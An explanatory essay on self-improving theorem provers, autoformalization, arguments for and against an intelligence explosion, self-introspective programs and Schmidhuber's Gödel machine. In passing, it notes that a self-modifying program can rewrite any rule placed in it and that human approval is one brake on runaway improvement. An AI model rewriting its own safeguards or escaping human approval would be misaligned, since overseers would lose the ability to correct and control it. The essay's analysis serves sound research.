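# Self-Improving Theorem Provers and the Intelligence Explosion

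## How a generative model and a theorem prover could improve each other

A theorem prover is a computer program that searches for mathematical proofs. Some provers learn from the proofs they have already found. A generative model (a trained system that produces text, code, statements or proofs, today usually a large language model) proposes a proof, and a second program checks it. The correct proofs are then used to train a better model, which attempts harder problems. Some writers expect that such a loop, once it includes the design of AI systems themselves, would set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid, self-sustaining rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that improve AI systems. Getting from a self-improving prover to an intelligence explosion requires several separate claims.

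### Formal proofs and the program that checks them

Mathematicians write proofs for one another in a mixture of prose and symbols, and they leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof leaves out nothing. Its author writes it in the language of a proof assistant, software such as Lean or Isabelle, so that a computer can check every step. Here is a complete one in Lean:

```lean
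theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem and states that a + b equals b + a for any natural numbers a and b. The word `by` opens the proof. The second line is the whole proof, and it only applies `Nat.add_comm`, a theorem from Lean's library, to a and b.

Suppose a program had to find that second line. It might first try `rfl`, the command for two expressions that become identical once Lean computes them out. Lean rejects this because there is nothing to compute when a and b are unknown. The program might then try `exact Nat.add_comm b a`, which Lean also rejects because it proves b + a = a + b instead of a + b = b + a. The third attempt passes. The program making these attempts is the prover. The proof checker, a small fixed program that Lean users call the kernel, makes the final decision on a finished proof. Failed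 attempts waste only computing time, because the kernel doesn't accept any of them.

*Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains that in Lean every statement is a type and every proof is an expression. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the expression has the right type, much as a programming language rejects a word where a number is required. Longer proofs use tactics, commands that replace the current goal with simpler goals until none remain. Proofs can cite theorems from Lean's main library, mathlib, which held 161,483 of them when the paper was written.

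The Google researcher Christian Szegedy points out in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that engineers can attach subroutines of any complexity to a proof assistant without endangering the correctness of its proofs, because the kernel stays the same while everything around it changes. These subroutines can include neural networks that nobody understands.

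### One round of the loop

The process could start with a model that can already prove some theorems and a stock of formal statements that have no formal proof yet. These statements, some of which will be false, may come from an existing library, from textbooks by way of a translator, or from the model's own conjectures.

The model produces many candidate proofs for each statement, either whole or one tactic at a time, with a search procedure choosing which branch to follow. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt therefore has about a 63 percent chance of finding a proof in a hundred attempts.

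The checker then tests each candidate proof. Acceptance means the statement is proved, but rejection doesn't show whether the statement is false or just hard to prove. The accepted proofs still need some filtering, because the checker accepts a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 as readily as a proof of something deep, and a large collection of trivial proofs is poor training data.

Accepted proofs have two uses. The new theorems join the library, where later proofs can cite them. The trainers also use the pairs of statement and proof to adjust the model's parameters, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the accepted proof when given the statement. Researchers call this expert iteration. They hope the adjustment also helps the model prove similar statements that are still unproved. If it raises the chance of proving some harder statement in a single attempt from one in ten thousand to one in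 a hundred, the chance of proving it within a hundred attempts rises from about 1 percent to about 63 percent. The next round starts with the adjusted model and the larger library.

This process appeals to Yang and colleagues largely because no human has to grade anything, and worked solutions in advanced mathematics are scarce and expensive to collect. But the loop can stall if the model has almost no chance of proving any remaining statement, because the checker then accepts no new proofs for the next model to learn from. The loop needs a steady supply of statements slightly harder than those the model can already prove, and the checker cannot provide them.

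Szegedy's (2020) slides, *A Promising Path To Autoformalization and General AI*, describe an early working example, his group's system DeepHOL, which worked in the proof assistant HOL Light. The prover logged its attempts, a filter turned the logs into training data, and the retrained model went back into the prover. A version that imitated human proofs proved 50 percent of the theorems in a library of core results and multivariate analysis. A version that ran the loop without any human proofs reached 56 percent, and combining the two methods reached 60 percent. Theorems proved at any point during the training run totaled 70 percent, so presumably no single model could prove them all.

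### Four loops that are easy to confuse

DeepHOL improved in one particular way. Discussions of self-improvement often slide from that way to others, and there are four worth keeping apart.

In Loop 1, a prover trains on its own proofs. Each round updates the prover's parameters, and the kernel checks every proof. The best-known example is AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

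Loop 2 adds a translator to the prover. The translator does autoformalization, which means automatically translating ordinary mathematical writing into a proof assistant's language. It supplies statements to prove, and the prover's successes and failures give some evidence about which translations were accurate. This test is already weaker than the one in loop 1, because the kernel can certify a proof of the translated statement but can't check whether that statement matches what the textbook's author meant.

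In Loop 3, a system rewrites its prover's code, including the search procedure, the tactics, and the rules for choosing what to try next. The usual test is a benchmark, which shows whether the new version solves more problems than the old one in the same time. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would make a rewrite only after proving that it is useful.

Loop 4 is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion. In this loop, a system uses its reasoning to design a better successor, perhaps with a different architecture or training method. No existing proof kernel can check the claim that a new design will be more capable, so someone has to build, train and measure it, which takes computing power and time.

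From loop 1 to loop 4, the possible changes become broader, but testing them becomes slower and less certain. Success in one loop is little evidence of success in the others. DeepHOL's loop updated the training data and retrained the model on it. Engineers remained responsible for rewriting the prover's code, redesigning the network and choosing a better training method. The loop showed recursive self-improvement, meaning improvement that also raises a system's ability to make further improvements, only in the limited sense that a better prover finds more proofs to train on.

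### The chain from a better prover to an intelligence explosion

The full argument needs all of the following links.

1. A prover trained on its own checked proofs keeps getting better over many rounds and does not soon level off.
2. A translator and a prover feed each other well enough that the supply of useful statements does not run out, and the system comes to cover most of mathematics.
3. Skill at formal mathematics carries over to reasoning in general, including programming and the kind of judgement that AI research requires.
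4. The system can turn this skill on its own machinery, first on its prover and scaffold (the code around a model that makes it a working agent) and then on the design of successors, and some test reliably separates real improvements from apparent ones.
5. Each successor is better at producing the next one, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.
6. Nothing outside the system, such as computing power, the duration of experiments or the need for human approval, holds the process to an ordinary pace.

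Links 1 and 2 are claims about theorem proving that experiments can test fairly directly, while links 5 and 6 are closer to economics. If each link had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a 26 percent chance. But the chain describes only one route. AI systems could automate AI research without a theorem prover, in which case a failure at link 1 would not matter but links 4 to 6 still would.

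### Good's machine and Urban's loop

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the idea of a generative model and a theorem prover improving each other. The statistician I. J. Good described it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*. That version ends with the remark that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. A longer quotation in a book excerpt on Bookmate adds Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

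Good's passage is very short given how much people have relied on it. It assumes that the ultraintelligent machine already exists, so it skips links 1 to 3. Link 4 follows almost by definition. For link 5, Good offers only the word "unquestionably", which is the least justified word in the passage, because each further improvement could be harder than the last even for a machine that is better than every human designer.

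The more recent work comes from automated reasoning, and largely from Josef Urban in Prague, who was still working on it in 2026 with a project in formal topology. *Machine Learner for Automated Reasoning 0.4 and 0.5* (Kaliszyk, Urban and Vyskočil, 2014) traces the work to experiments that Urban published in 2004 and 2006. He had translated the library of Mizar, an old proof assistant, into a form that automatic provers could read. A prover given thousands of facts at once tends to spend its search on irrelevant ones, so he used earlier proofs to predict which facts a new conjecture would need.

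In 2007 Urban built MaLARea, a system that learned from its own proofs and used what it learned to find more (in Sutcliffe, Urban and Schulz, eds., 2007, *Empirically Successful Automated Reasoning in Large Theories*). He described the method as "deduce, learn from it, and loop". MaLARea ran two existing provers, E and SPASS, on 252 related problems. From each proof it recorded the theorem's symbols and the axioms used, and a simple statistical classifier learned from these records to rank axioms for a theorem based on its symbols. After a first pass, the system tried each unsolved problem with a handful of top-ranked axioms and a very short time limit. If it solved any, it retrained at once and returned to the fewest axioms and shortest time limit, in case what it had learned made other problems easy. If it solved none, it doubled the number of axioms. Once it reached 128, it quadrupled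 the time limit.

The system solved 142 problems with about a thousand lines of code, while E alone solved 89 and SPASS alone solved 81. E and SPASS did not change between rounds, so the whole gain came from choosing which facts to give them.

A few years later the group worked on improving how the provers themselves searched. Kaliszyk and colleagues describe a companion program, BliStr, that evolved new search strategies for E by testing them on training problems. With 300 seconds per problem, E had solved 518 of 1,000 training problems. After 30 hours of evolution, its new strategies solved about 650 in the same time. The strategies also helped on problems outside the training set. In a 2012 competition, MaLARea solved 257 of 400 problems with them and 214 without them. BliStr was an early system similar to loop 3, except that it tuned how E searched without changing E's code.

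### Szegedy's case for autoformalization

In a 2019 draft that credits Urban's pioneering work, Szegedy connects loops of this kind to general intelligence. He argues that machines would surpass people at general reasoning within a decade, and that the best way to get there is to first build a superhuman mathematician through autoformalization.

Szegedy takes mathematical reasoning to be reasoning about anything that can be specified precisely, whether it is a chip, a program or a physical model. In his view, a system that could learn to reason in virtually any branch of mathematics would therefore be a convincing demonstration of general intelligence. He thinks such a system would probably also be able to learn any science, once someone had formalized that science precisely. This is link 3, and it depends heavily on the formalization being done first. Much of what an AI researcher does,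 such as guessing which experiment is worth a month of computing time, has no formal statement, so the argument does not cover it.

Szegedy argues for using natural language even though a purely formal system would be simpler. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, but mathematics has no opponent, so a prover left to explore alone would need some measure of which theorems are interesting, and nobody has one. It might also build up definitions that people could not decipher, and people would have to formalize every new application by hand. Drawing on human papers and textbooks solves the problem of what to prove. Very little of that writing is formal, however, and formalizing it by hand is slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took over 20 person-years. The machine therefore has to translate the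 mathematics into formal language itself.

Szegedy also argues that reasoning and translation help each other. A better reasoner can fill larger holes in an informal argument, and a better translator produces more data to guide the reasoner. He concludes that a system that learns both skills together is easier to build than a system for either one. He also thinks mathematics is a better place to begin than programming, because a program generated from a verbal description may run without errors and still do the wrong thing, leaving the system no signal to learn from. The system can at least try to prove or refute a mathematical statement.

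The obvious design would generate several formal versions of each sentence and keep one that is provable and not trivial. Szegedy lists four ways this could fail. The first translator may be too weak to start the loop. A filter that is too lax may let mistranslations into the training data, making each translator worse than the last. The system may get stuck on false statements that it can never verify. Or it may master one field and never move on to the next.

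His own design avoids direct translation. It places formal statements and printed pages in one common space, where each is a list of n numbers (a vector) and statements with similar meanings lie close together. Three neural networks do the work:

- e: S → ℝⁿ assigns a vector to each formal statement in the set S.
- a: ℝᵏˣˡ → ℝⁿ takes an image of a page, k by l pixels, and predicts the vector that a correct formal version would have.
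- g takes a proven statement, a target vector and the vector of a possible premise, and scores which inference rules to apply next and how useful the premise would be.

In each round, *a* first turns the pages into target points. The system then applies inference rules to theorems it has already proved, with *g* guiding the search towards the targets. Every statement it derives is true because the rules preserve truth. When it derives a nontrivial statement close to a target, that statement and the target's page become a new training pair for *a*. The system retrains *e* on which theorems were used in which derivations, and *g* on how close its derivations came to the targets. *g* can also learn from a derivation that missed its target by treating the statement it reached as the goal.

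Starting the search from a vector tolerates more error than translating directly, because a slightly wrong vector still starts the search near the right place, while one wrong symbol ruins a translation. The method can also get started in a new field, because the field's basic facts are the easiest to reach by exploration.

To get started, Szegedy suggests a word-level dictionary for fewer than a thousand definitions, a few hundred matched statements from the book on the Kepler proof, and a pair of translators trained so that a statement translated by one and then back by the other returns unchanged. He considers it "highly uncertain" how much of this would be enough to make the loop sustain itself. He also worries about filtering, because a true statement near the target may still not be what the page asserts. As rules of thumb, he suggests distrusting statements that are very long or provable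 without the results the text relies on, and translating statements back into prose to compare them with the original.

If all this worked, Szegedy expected it to yield a reasoning engine that other AI systems could use as a component and that could be adapted to programming, where it would produce a specification, the code and a proof of correctness together. The argument covers only links 1 to 3 and touches on link 4 where it discusses artificial programmers. The draft mentions open-ended self-improvement but doesn't argue that the improvements would compound or come quickly. The abstract of the version published under the same title (Szegedy, 2020) more modestly calls autoformalization "a promising path", whereas the draft's abstract suggested it might be the most promising one.

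*What is "human-level mathematical reasoning"?*, in the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, objects to the forecast of a human-level mathematical reasoning engine within ten years on the grounds that it is not clear there is exactly one human level to reach. This matters for link 2, since "covers most of mathematics" could mean checking routine lemmas or inventing a new field.

Later work has supported Szegedy's general idea more than his specific design. He had judged direct translation brittle and unlikely to work. Three years later, *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, which he wrote with Wu, Jiang and others, reported that large language models translated 25.3 percent of a set of competition problems perfectly. The problems were short and self-contained, but translating them required neither page images nor a shared vector space. Szegedy has since moved to Morph Labs, and TWIML AI's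 *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* describes his current aim as producing machine-checked data to train models that surpass human scientists in specialized domains.

His worry about filtering remains more relevant than his networks. Slides from the Topos Institute (2026), a mathematical research institute, praise the progress of autoformalization in 2025 but note that people were still checking and correcting the translations. The first open challenge they list is whether the formal statement is the same as the original.

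## The argument that a system aware of its own reasoning can improve without limit

Unlike most research tools, a prover could in principle reason about its own search code, proof methods and training procedure much as it reasons about a theorem, because all three are precise objects. It could then improve the parts of itself that produce improvements. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2017) distinguishes this from ordinary upgrades. More memory or a faster processor helps almost any system, but merely acquiring hardware doesn't make a system better at improving itself. To improve recursively, the system would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

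As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. The system can represent its own code, proof methods and training accurately enough to reason about them.
2. By reasoning about them, it can find changes that make it better at finding further changes.
3. It can make those changes and tell which ones worked.
4. Every version of the system has another such change within reach, and the gains do not shrink towards nothing.
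5. Therefore the system keeps improving, up to whatever limit physics sets.

One could call the ability in the first premise meta-awareness, but the term is not standard. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) uses "functional self-awareness" for a system's working model of its identity, goals and authority, and of the likely effects of improving itself. The paper tests each of these separately and does not infer consciousness from a system's fluent talk about itself. Other writers prefer "introspection". The argument requires only that the system have a usable description of itself, whether or not it has inner experience.

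### Chalmers's induction

The best-known careful version of the case for an explosion, in the philosopher Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010), doesn't mention self-awareness. It starts from Good's short passage and defines three levels of intelligence. AI is a system at least as intelligent as an average person, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++.

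Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision to stop. Chalmers also allows centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each step after it. Progress from AI to AI++ that took sixty years would fit his argument, though few people would call it an explosion.

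Good's reasoning supports the last step. If people designed a machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and so on through AI₁, AI₂ and AI₃.

This only shows that the sequence keeps rising. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if each step is much smaller than the one before, the sequence approaches a ceiling. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions exclude this case, because they require each generation to exceed the previous one by at least some fixed positive amount δ. After n generations the system is at least nδ above its starting point, so enough generations will close any gap.

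The answer is correct, but it requires an explanation of why a step of at least δ is always available, even to a system that has used up the easy ideas. Chalmers's explanation is the proportionality thesis. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) summarizes it as the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

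Suppose that people at level 100 on some scale can build a machine at level 110. If the ratio holds at every level, that machine can build one at 121, which can build one at about 133, and so on without limit. Now suppose instead that each gain is half the previous one, so the machine at 110 builds one at 115, which builds one at 117.5. This sequence never passes 120. In both cases a more intelligent designer builds a more intelligent machine, as Good claimed, so we can't infer from his claim which case we are in. Chalmers considered denying the thesis that gains stay proportional the most promising way to resist the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators concentrated on it.

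The thesis also leaves open how long a generation takes. With gains of 10 percent and generations that always last two years, a system would be about 2.6 times as intelligent after twenty years. Chalmers describes a faster case, in which each machine is also twice as fast as its designer. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on. These times add up to four years, so an infinite number of generations would fit into that period, which would be a singularity in the strict sense. Chalmers accepts that physical law would interrupt the process, though he thinks human brains are unlikely to be near the physical limits.

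*Against the singularity hypothesis* defines a singularity hypothesis by three components: a quantity, accelerating growth in that quantity, and a resulting discontinuity in human history. If each generation gains exactly δ and takes the same amount of time, growth is steady, not accelerating. So even a successful induction falls short of a singularity unless the gains get bigger or the generations get shorter.

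### Walsh's objections and Yampolskiy's replies

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Walsh (2016) expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons to doubt that their intelligence would then grow exponentially beyond ours. Yampolskiy answered each reason a year later.

The most important objection is what Walsh calls the "meta-intelligence" argument, that skill at a task is different from the ability to improve that skill. He quotes Chalmers's claim that soon after people produce an AI by machine learning, they will probably be able to improve the learning algorithm and so reach AI+. Walsh objects that a system might use machine learning to get better at proving mathematical identities and still be unable to improve the learning algorithm. By 2016 deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition and computer vision, but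 better speech recognition had not improved deep learning, which people had improved with difficulty. Walsh adds that people find it far easier to learn a task than to become better at learning.

Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligent system by definition surpasses people in every domain, including AI research, so if anyone can make a more intelligent successor, it can. He nevertheless calls this objection probably the strongest, because nobody knows whether such improvement is possible.

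His reply works for the machine that Good described only because the definition of that machine already includes the disputed skill. It doesn't work for a prover, because the definition of a prover allows a system to surpass every mathematician at finding proofs and still be poor at choosing training data or designing a network. Walsh's objection amounts to a doubt about the proportionality thesis, and the objection holds for a theorem prover.

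Walsh also points to diminishing returns. If each generation improves by half as much as the last, the system never exceeds twice its original intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that some shrinking gains still add up without limit, as in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on. They do, but that sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so his example allows unlimited improvement but not an explosion. His other suggestion, that a better system may make more valuable discoveries, is more relevant, but it assumes the proportionality thesis again.

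Another objection, from Walsh, is that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy speculates that a dog might learn to play decently with thousands of years of training, and notes that IQ tests are timed, so extra speed would raise the score. Neither reply is strong, since he admits that the first is speculation, and the way people score a test doesn't settle what intelligence is. But Walsh's objection also doesn't apply to Chalmers's induction, which treats speed and intelligence as separate. Speed matters there only because it shortens each generation.

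Walsh then asks why human intelligence should be the tipping point, and suspects that believers have assumed people are clever enough to start the process. Yampolskiy replies that the human level is special because of the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a person following rules with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. This doesn't answer Walsh's question, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory can also compute anything a Turing machine can. Chalmers similarly notes, in reply to another critic, that mice, ordinary people and Einstein could all belong to the same computational class.

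Walsh's argument about the limits of intelligence is weaker. Physical laws constrain any machine, but Yampolskiy is right that the limits may be so far above human intelligence that they make no practical difference. Walsh had already pointed out that nothing guarantees this. Neither has evidence for where the limits lie, so Walsh's objection refutes only the claim that improvement can continue literally without limit. Yampolskiy also suggests that the physical constants may be changing, but this adds nothing useful.

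The last objection comes from computational complexity. Some problems have no algorithm at all, and others become harder faster than computers improve. Suppose a prover tries every possible sequence of steps, with two options at each step. A computer a thousand times faster would let it search for proofs only about ten steps longer. Yampolskiy successfully answers this objection by pointing out that a system doesn't have to solve every problem to be superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems left. Still, extra speed helps so little in this example that a prover would have to improve by choosing its steps better.

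### If mathematics comes first

The meta-intelligence objection matters most if AI far surpasses people in mathematics before it does so elsewhere. One reason to expect that order appears in *prediction on mathematics and ai*, an undated personal page, whose author thinks pure mathematics offers almost unlimited self-play while most applied subjects do not. (Szegedy's point about the missing opponent counts against this.)

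*Will There Be a Superhuman AI Mathematician?*, by the computer scientist Arora, questions two common reasons to doubt that there will be one. The first is that human-made training data limits what AI can learn. The second is that Gödel's theorem, or the apparent lack of a fast method for a large family of search problems, is a barrier. Both reasons seem weak, because a loop with a proof checker produces correct proofs that no human wrote, and the theoretical barriers apply to human mathematicians too. The abstract of a Princeton talk, *How could a Superhuman AI mathematician come about?*, describes self-improvement through synthetic data, reinforcement learning and formal verification. It also reports a system that achieved the best result at the time on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a benchmark of mathematical proofs, for $20 to $30 per problem.

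AI could become superhuman at mathematics without an intelligence explosion. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a period of several years, in the late 2020s or early 2030s, in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics and other formal subjects but still worse than people at most white-collar jobs. In this scenario, world economic growth stays below 10 percent a year, and the step from proofs to AI research is still missing.

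### A program that contains its own description

A defender of the meta-awareness argument might say that systems lack the self-knowledge they need to keep improving. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) develop this idea mathematically in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can simulate its own operation and use the result to choose changes.

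The argument is modeled on the work on self-reproducing machines that the mathematician John von Neumann began in the late 1940s. Factories make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and sometimes more so. Von Neumann explained the difference by proposing a critical size of "complication". Machines below it build simpler machines, but machines above it can build equally or more complex ones, and the process can become "explosive". He never defined complication precisely, but he connected the threshold to self-reproduction and showed how a machine could reproduce.

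His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates the tape, and a controller. The tape describes all three parts. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape and the constructor build a new machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine. The machine avoids an infinite regress of descriptions inside descriptions by using the tape both as instructions and as an object to copy. A copying error that damages the three core parts leaves the offspring sterile, but an error in some additional part passes to later generations and may be useful.

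A programmer can do the same thing in one line. This Python program, a slightly shorter version of the example that Zhang and colleagues give, prints its own text exactly:

```python
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks corresponds to the tape. It is a template of the whole program, with `%r` marking the gap. The final command fills the gap with the template itself, including its quotation marks, and prints the result. The doubled percent sign is printed as a single one.

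Kleene's second recursion theorem generalizes the trick. For any procedure f that always finishes and turns the text of one program into the text of another, the theorem guarantees that some program e behaves exactly like f(e), the program that f makes from e. In symbols, φₑ ≃ φ_f(e), where φₑ is the function that program e computes. In practice, a programmer can write code as though it already had a copy of its own source.

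Now let f be the instruction "simulate this program for at most T steps". The theorem then gives a program that simulates itself, which the mathematician Nigel Cutland called introspection. The time limit is necessary because a full simulation of a program that never stops would also never stop. Zhang and colleagues add an evaluator, V, which scores the simulation, and a modifier, M, which rewrites the source based on the score. The program runs the simulation, V and M in order and outputs its successor, which does the same. If V accepts only changes that are proven useful, the design becomes equivalent to the Gödel machine.

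The paper conjectures that AI has a threshold like von Neumann's, though it proves only a narrower result. Below the threshold, self-improvement would stall or decay, and above it each round would bring a real gain.

According to one theorem, a system that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself in any way, without being given its own code from outside, must contain a description of itself and some means of expanding that description. In the proof, the system makes an edit that changes nothing, which requires it to output its entire source. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system has to rebuild the source from a stored description, as the Python program does.

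The theorem's two conditions are much stronger than self-improvement requires. An AI agent that is allowed to read its own code files on disk doesn't need a built-in description of itself. It also doesn't need to be able to rewrite every part of itself, since improving a few important parts could be enough. Zhang and colleagues respond that a system which gets its code from outside is not autonomous. That is a fair point, but an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on that kind of autonomy.

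Another theorem holds that an introspective program can reach every possible source code through a series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that counts through all possible texts in order. Reaching a particular program of 1,000 binary digits this way could take around 10³⁰¹ steps. The theorem shows that the program can edit any part of itself, but it gives no reason to think the edits would be improvements. This matters for safety because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the program can also rewrite any rule written into it, so only something outside the program can enforce such a rule unconditionally.

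### What language models know about themselves

Proving that a self-simulating program exists doesn't show that language models resemble one. To assess whether they do, Zhang and colleagues review published experiments. They find that language models have a partial ability to model themselves, a weak ability to predict their own behavior, an unreliable ability to detect their own errors, and a shallow ability to use the results to change themselves. Zhang and colleagues call this combination "quasi-introspection".

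The most informative experiments test whether a model knows anything about itself that an outsider could not learn by watching it. Binder and colleagues (2025) had one model predict its own behavior in situations held out from training, and had a second model, trained on the first model's behavior, make the same predictions. The first model did significantly better, which suggests that it had some information about itself beyond its visible behavior. Otherwise, the two should have done equally well.

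Song and colleagues (2025) came to a different conclusion after testing 21 models on language. They measured the probability each model assigned to a piece of text, and separately asked it directly to judge the language. If a model had special access to itself, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a similar model's, but they did not. General similarity between models explained the agreement between answers and probabilities. In related work, models could estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is, but they estimated another model's temperature just as accurately.

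These results can both be right, since predicting one's own behavior and reporting one's knowledge of grammar are different tasks. Other studies in the review are just as mixed. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models could describe tendencies they had acquired during fine-tuning (a further round of training), such as a preference for risk. Lindsey (2026) found that a Claude 4 model had some control over concepts represented inside it, though the effect depended heavily on the prompt's wording and on which layer of the network was examined.

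The larger gap in the evidence for the meta-awareness argument is that these experiments test only whether a model can predict or describe itself as it is. A self-improving designer needs to predict what a change to its code or training would do before anyone makes it, and success in these experiments is weak evidence that a model can do that.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the shortfall to a system's limited access to its own workings. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and there are far too many of them to fit in the text it can read at once. Gödel Agent rewrites the code around its language model but leaves the model unchanged. Even if developers gave a system tools for reading and editing its weights, it would still have to work out what they do. Similarly, Yampolskiy notes that people have access to their own DNA but still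 don't understand how it produces their intelligence.

### Whether a self-improving system has to know itself

Nobody has shown that self-improvement in general requires self-knowledge, and the older provers are evidence that it doesn't. MaLARea improved by recording which facts had helped in earlier proofs, and BliStr by testing new search strategies. Neither had any model of its own reasoning. When the engineer Igor Aleksander argued that designing a mind greater than ours would require complete self-knowledge, Chalmers replied that artificial evolution and machine learning could produce such a mind without it. The definition of recursive self-improvement in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also allows for improvement without self-knowledge, because it includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build an entirely new AI system. The second kind needs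 to understand the design it is working on, which may have little in common with its own.

Self-knowledge is also not enough for a system to improve. The one-line Python program has a perfect description of itself and will never improve anything. A system that can change itself must also recognize which changes are improvements. Zhang and colleagues use Rice's theorem, a standard result about programs, to show that no procedure can decide correctly for every possible successor whether it is better. A system can get around this by testing particular successors for a limited time. A harder problem is that a system could understand itself completely and find that no better successors remain within reach.

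Self-knowledge could reduce the number of trials a system needs to find an improvement. If one change in a thousand helps and the system picks changes at random, it needs about a thousand trials on average to find a good one. If self-knowledge raises the odds to one in twenty, it needs about twenty. A prover gains little from this when searching for proofs, because the kernel can reject a bad attempt with almost no computation. The benefit is far larger when the system designs a successor, because a single trial can mean training a new model.

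## What can be proved about a machine that rewrites itself

If a system could prove in advance that a change to itself would help, it would not have to train and test a successor to find out. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) presents a design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

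### The Gödel machine step by step

The machine runs on an ordinary computer for a lifetime of T time steps. At each step it may receive a reward r, a number that its designers define. It tries to maximize its utility u, the total reward it can expect from the present time t to the end of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of its surroundings, and E stands for the expected value.

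The initial program has two parts that share the computer's time. A problem solver deals with the outside world, and it can be any existing learning method, even a poor one. A proof searcher looks for useful rewrites. The program also contains a set of axioms, which cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory (for example, the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps);
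- the environment, meaning whatever the designers know about how the surroundings respond, which may be very little;
- the rewards, the cost of each computation, and the way these add up to utility;
- the text of the initial program itself;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

Including the program's own text is not circular, for the same reason that the one-line Python program could print itself.

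The searcher tests short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few special instructions. One copies in an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction can add a line that doesn't follow, so the finished proof needs no separate check. A third instruction reads part of the machine's memory and adds a theorem stating its contents, because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

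A proof technique can also write a candidate, which is a program that would carry out a rewrite. The search goes on until the machine proves a target theorem about the current candidate:

u(switch to the candidate at time t₁) > u(keep the present program at time t₁)

The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. If t₁ has not passed, the machine waits until then and transfers control to the candidate, which may overwrite the problem solver, the proof searcher and the axioms.

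The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, not calculate either one. Schmidhuber's example is an edit that makes one of the searcher's subroutines twice as fast. If making the edit takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the edit is worth making, whatever the exact gain. The machine may replace its utility function too, but only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

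### Why one proof covers every later rewrite

By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, a machine that accepts the first improvement it can prove does not give up a larger gain for a smaller one. The target theorem compares the value of switching now with the value of keeping the present program. Keeping the present program means continuing to search, so its value already includes that of any better candidate the search would find later.

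Suppose the current candidate is worth 100 units of reward, and that by searching longer the machine would find one worth 150 but use up 10 units in the search. Keeping the present program is then worth 140. The target theorem would be that 100 is greater than 140, which is false, so the machine cannot prove it and keeps searching.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If the designers' description of the environment is consistent but false, the machine can correctly derive that a harmful rewrite is useful.

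The same reasoning applies to higher levels of self-improvement. The left-hand side of the target theorem includes all the reward after the switch, and so reflects the effects of every later rewrite that the new code makes. A single proof therefore covers all the levels at once, and the machine does not need separate tests for changes to its problem solver, changes to the method that improves the problem solver, and so on.

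The global optimality theorem only compares switching now with continuing the present search. It doesn't show that the candidate is the best possible program or that the machine will ever find a candidate, so a Gödel machine that never proves a target theorem still satisfies it. Higher utility also doesn't have to mean more intelligence. Schmidhuber points out that if the environment rewards the machine for repeating one simple action forever, it may delete its proof searcher to act faster. The theorem therefore doesn't support the claim that each successor is better at producing the next.

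It also gives no information about speed. Schmidhuber proves a separate theorem about the initial searcher, which divides its time among proof techniques according to their length. A technique written with l instructions from a set of K gets a share of K⁻ˡ. If some technique alone would find the proof in f steps, the searcher finds it in about f × Kˡ steps. Computer scientists call this an optimal order of growth because Kˡ stays constant as the problems get harder.

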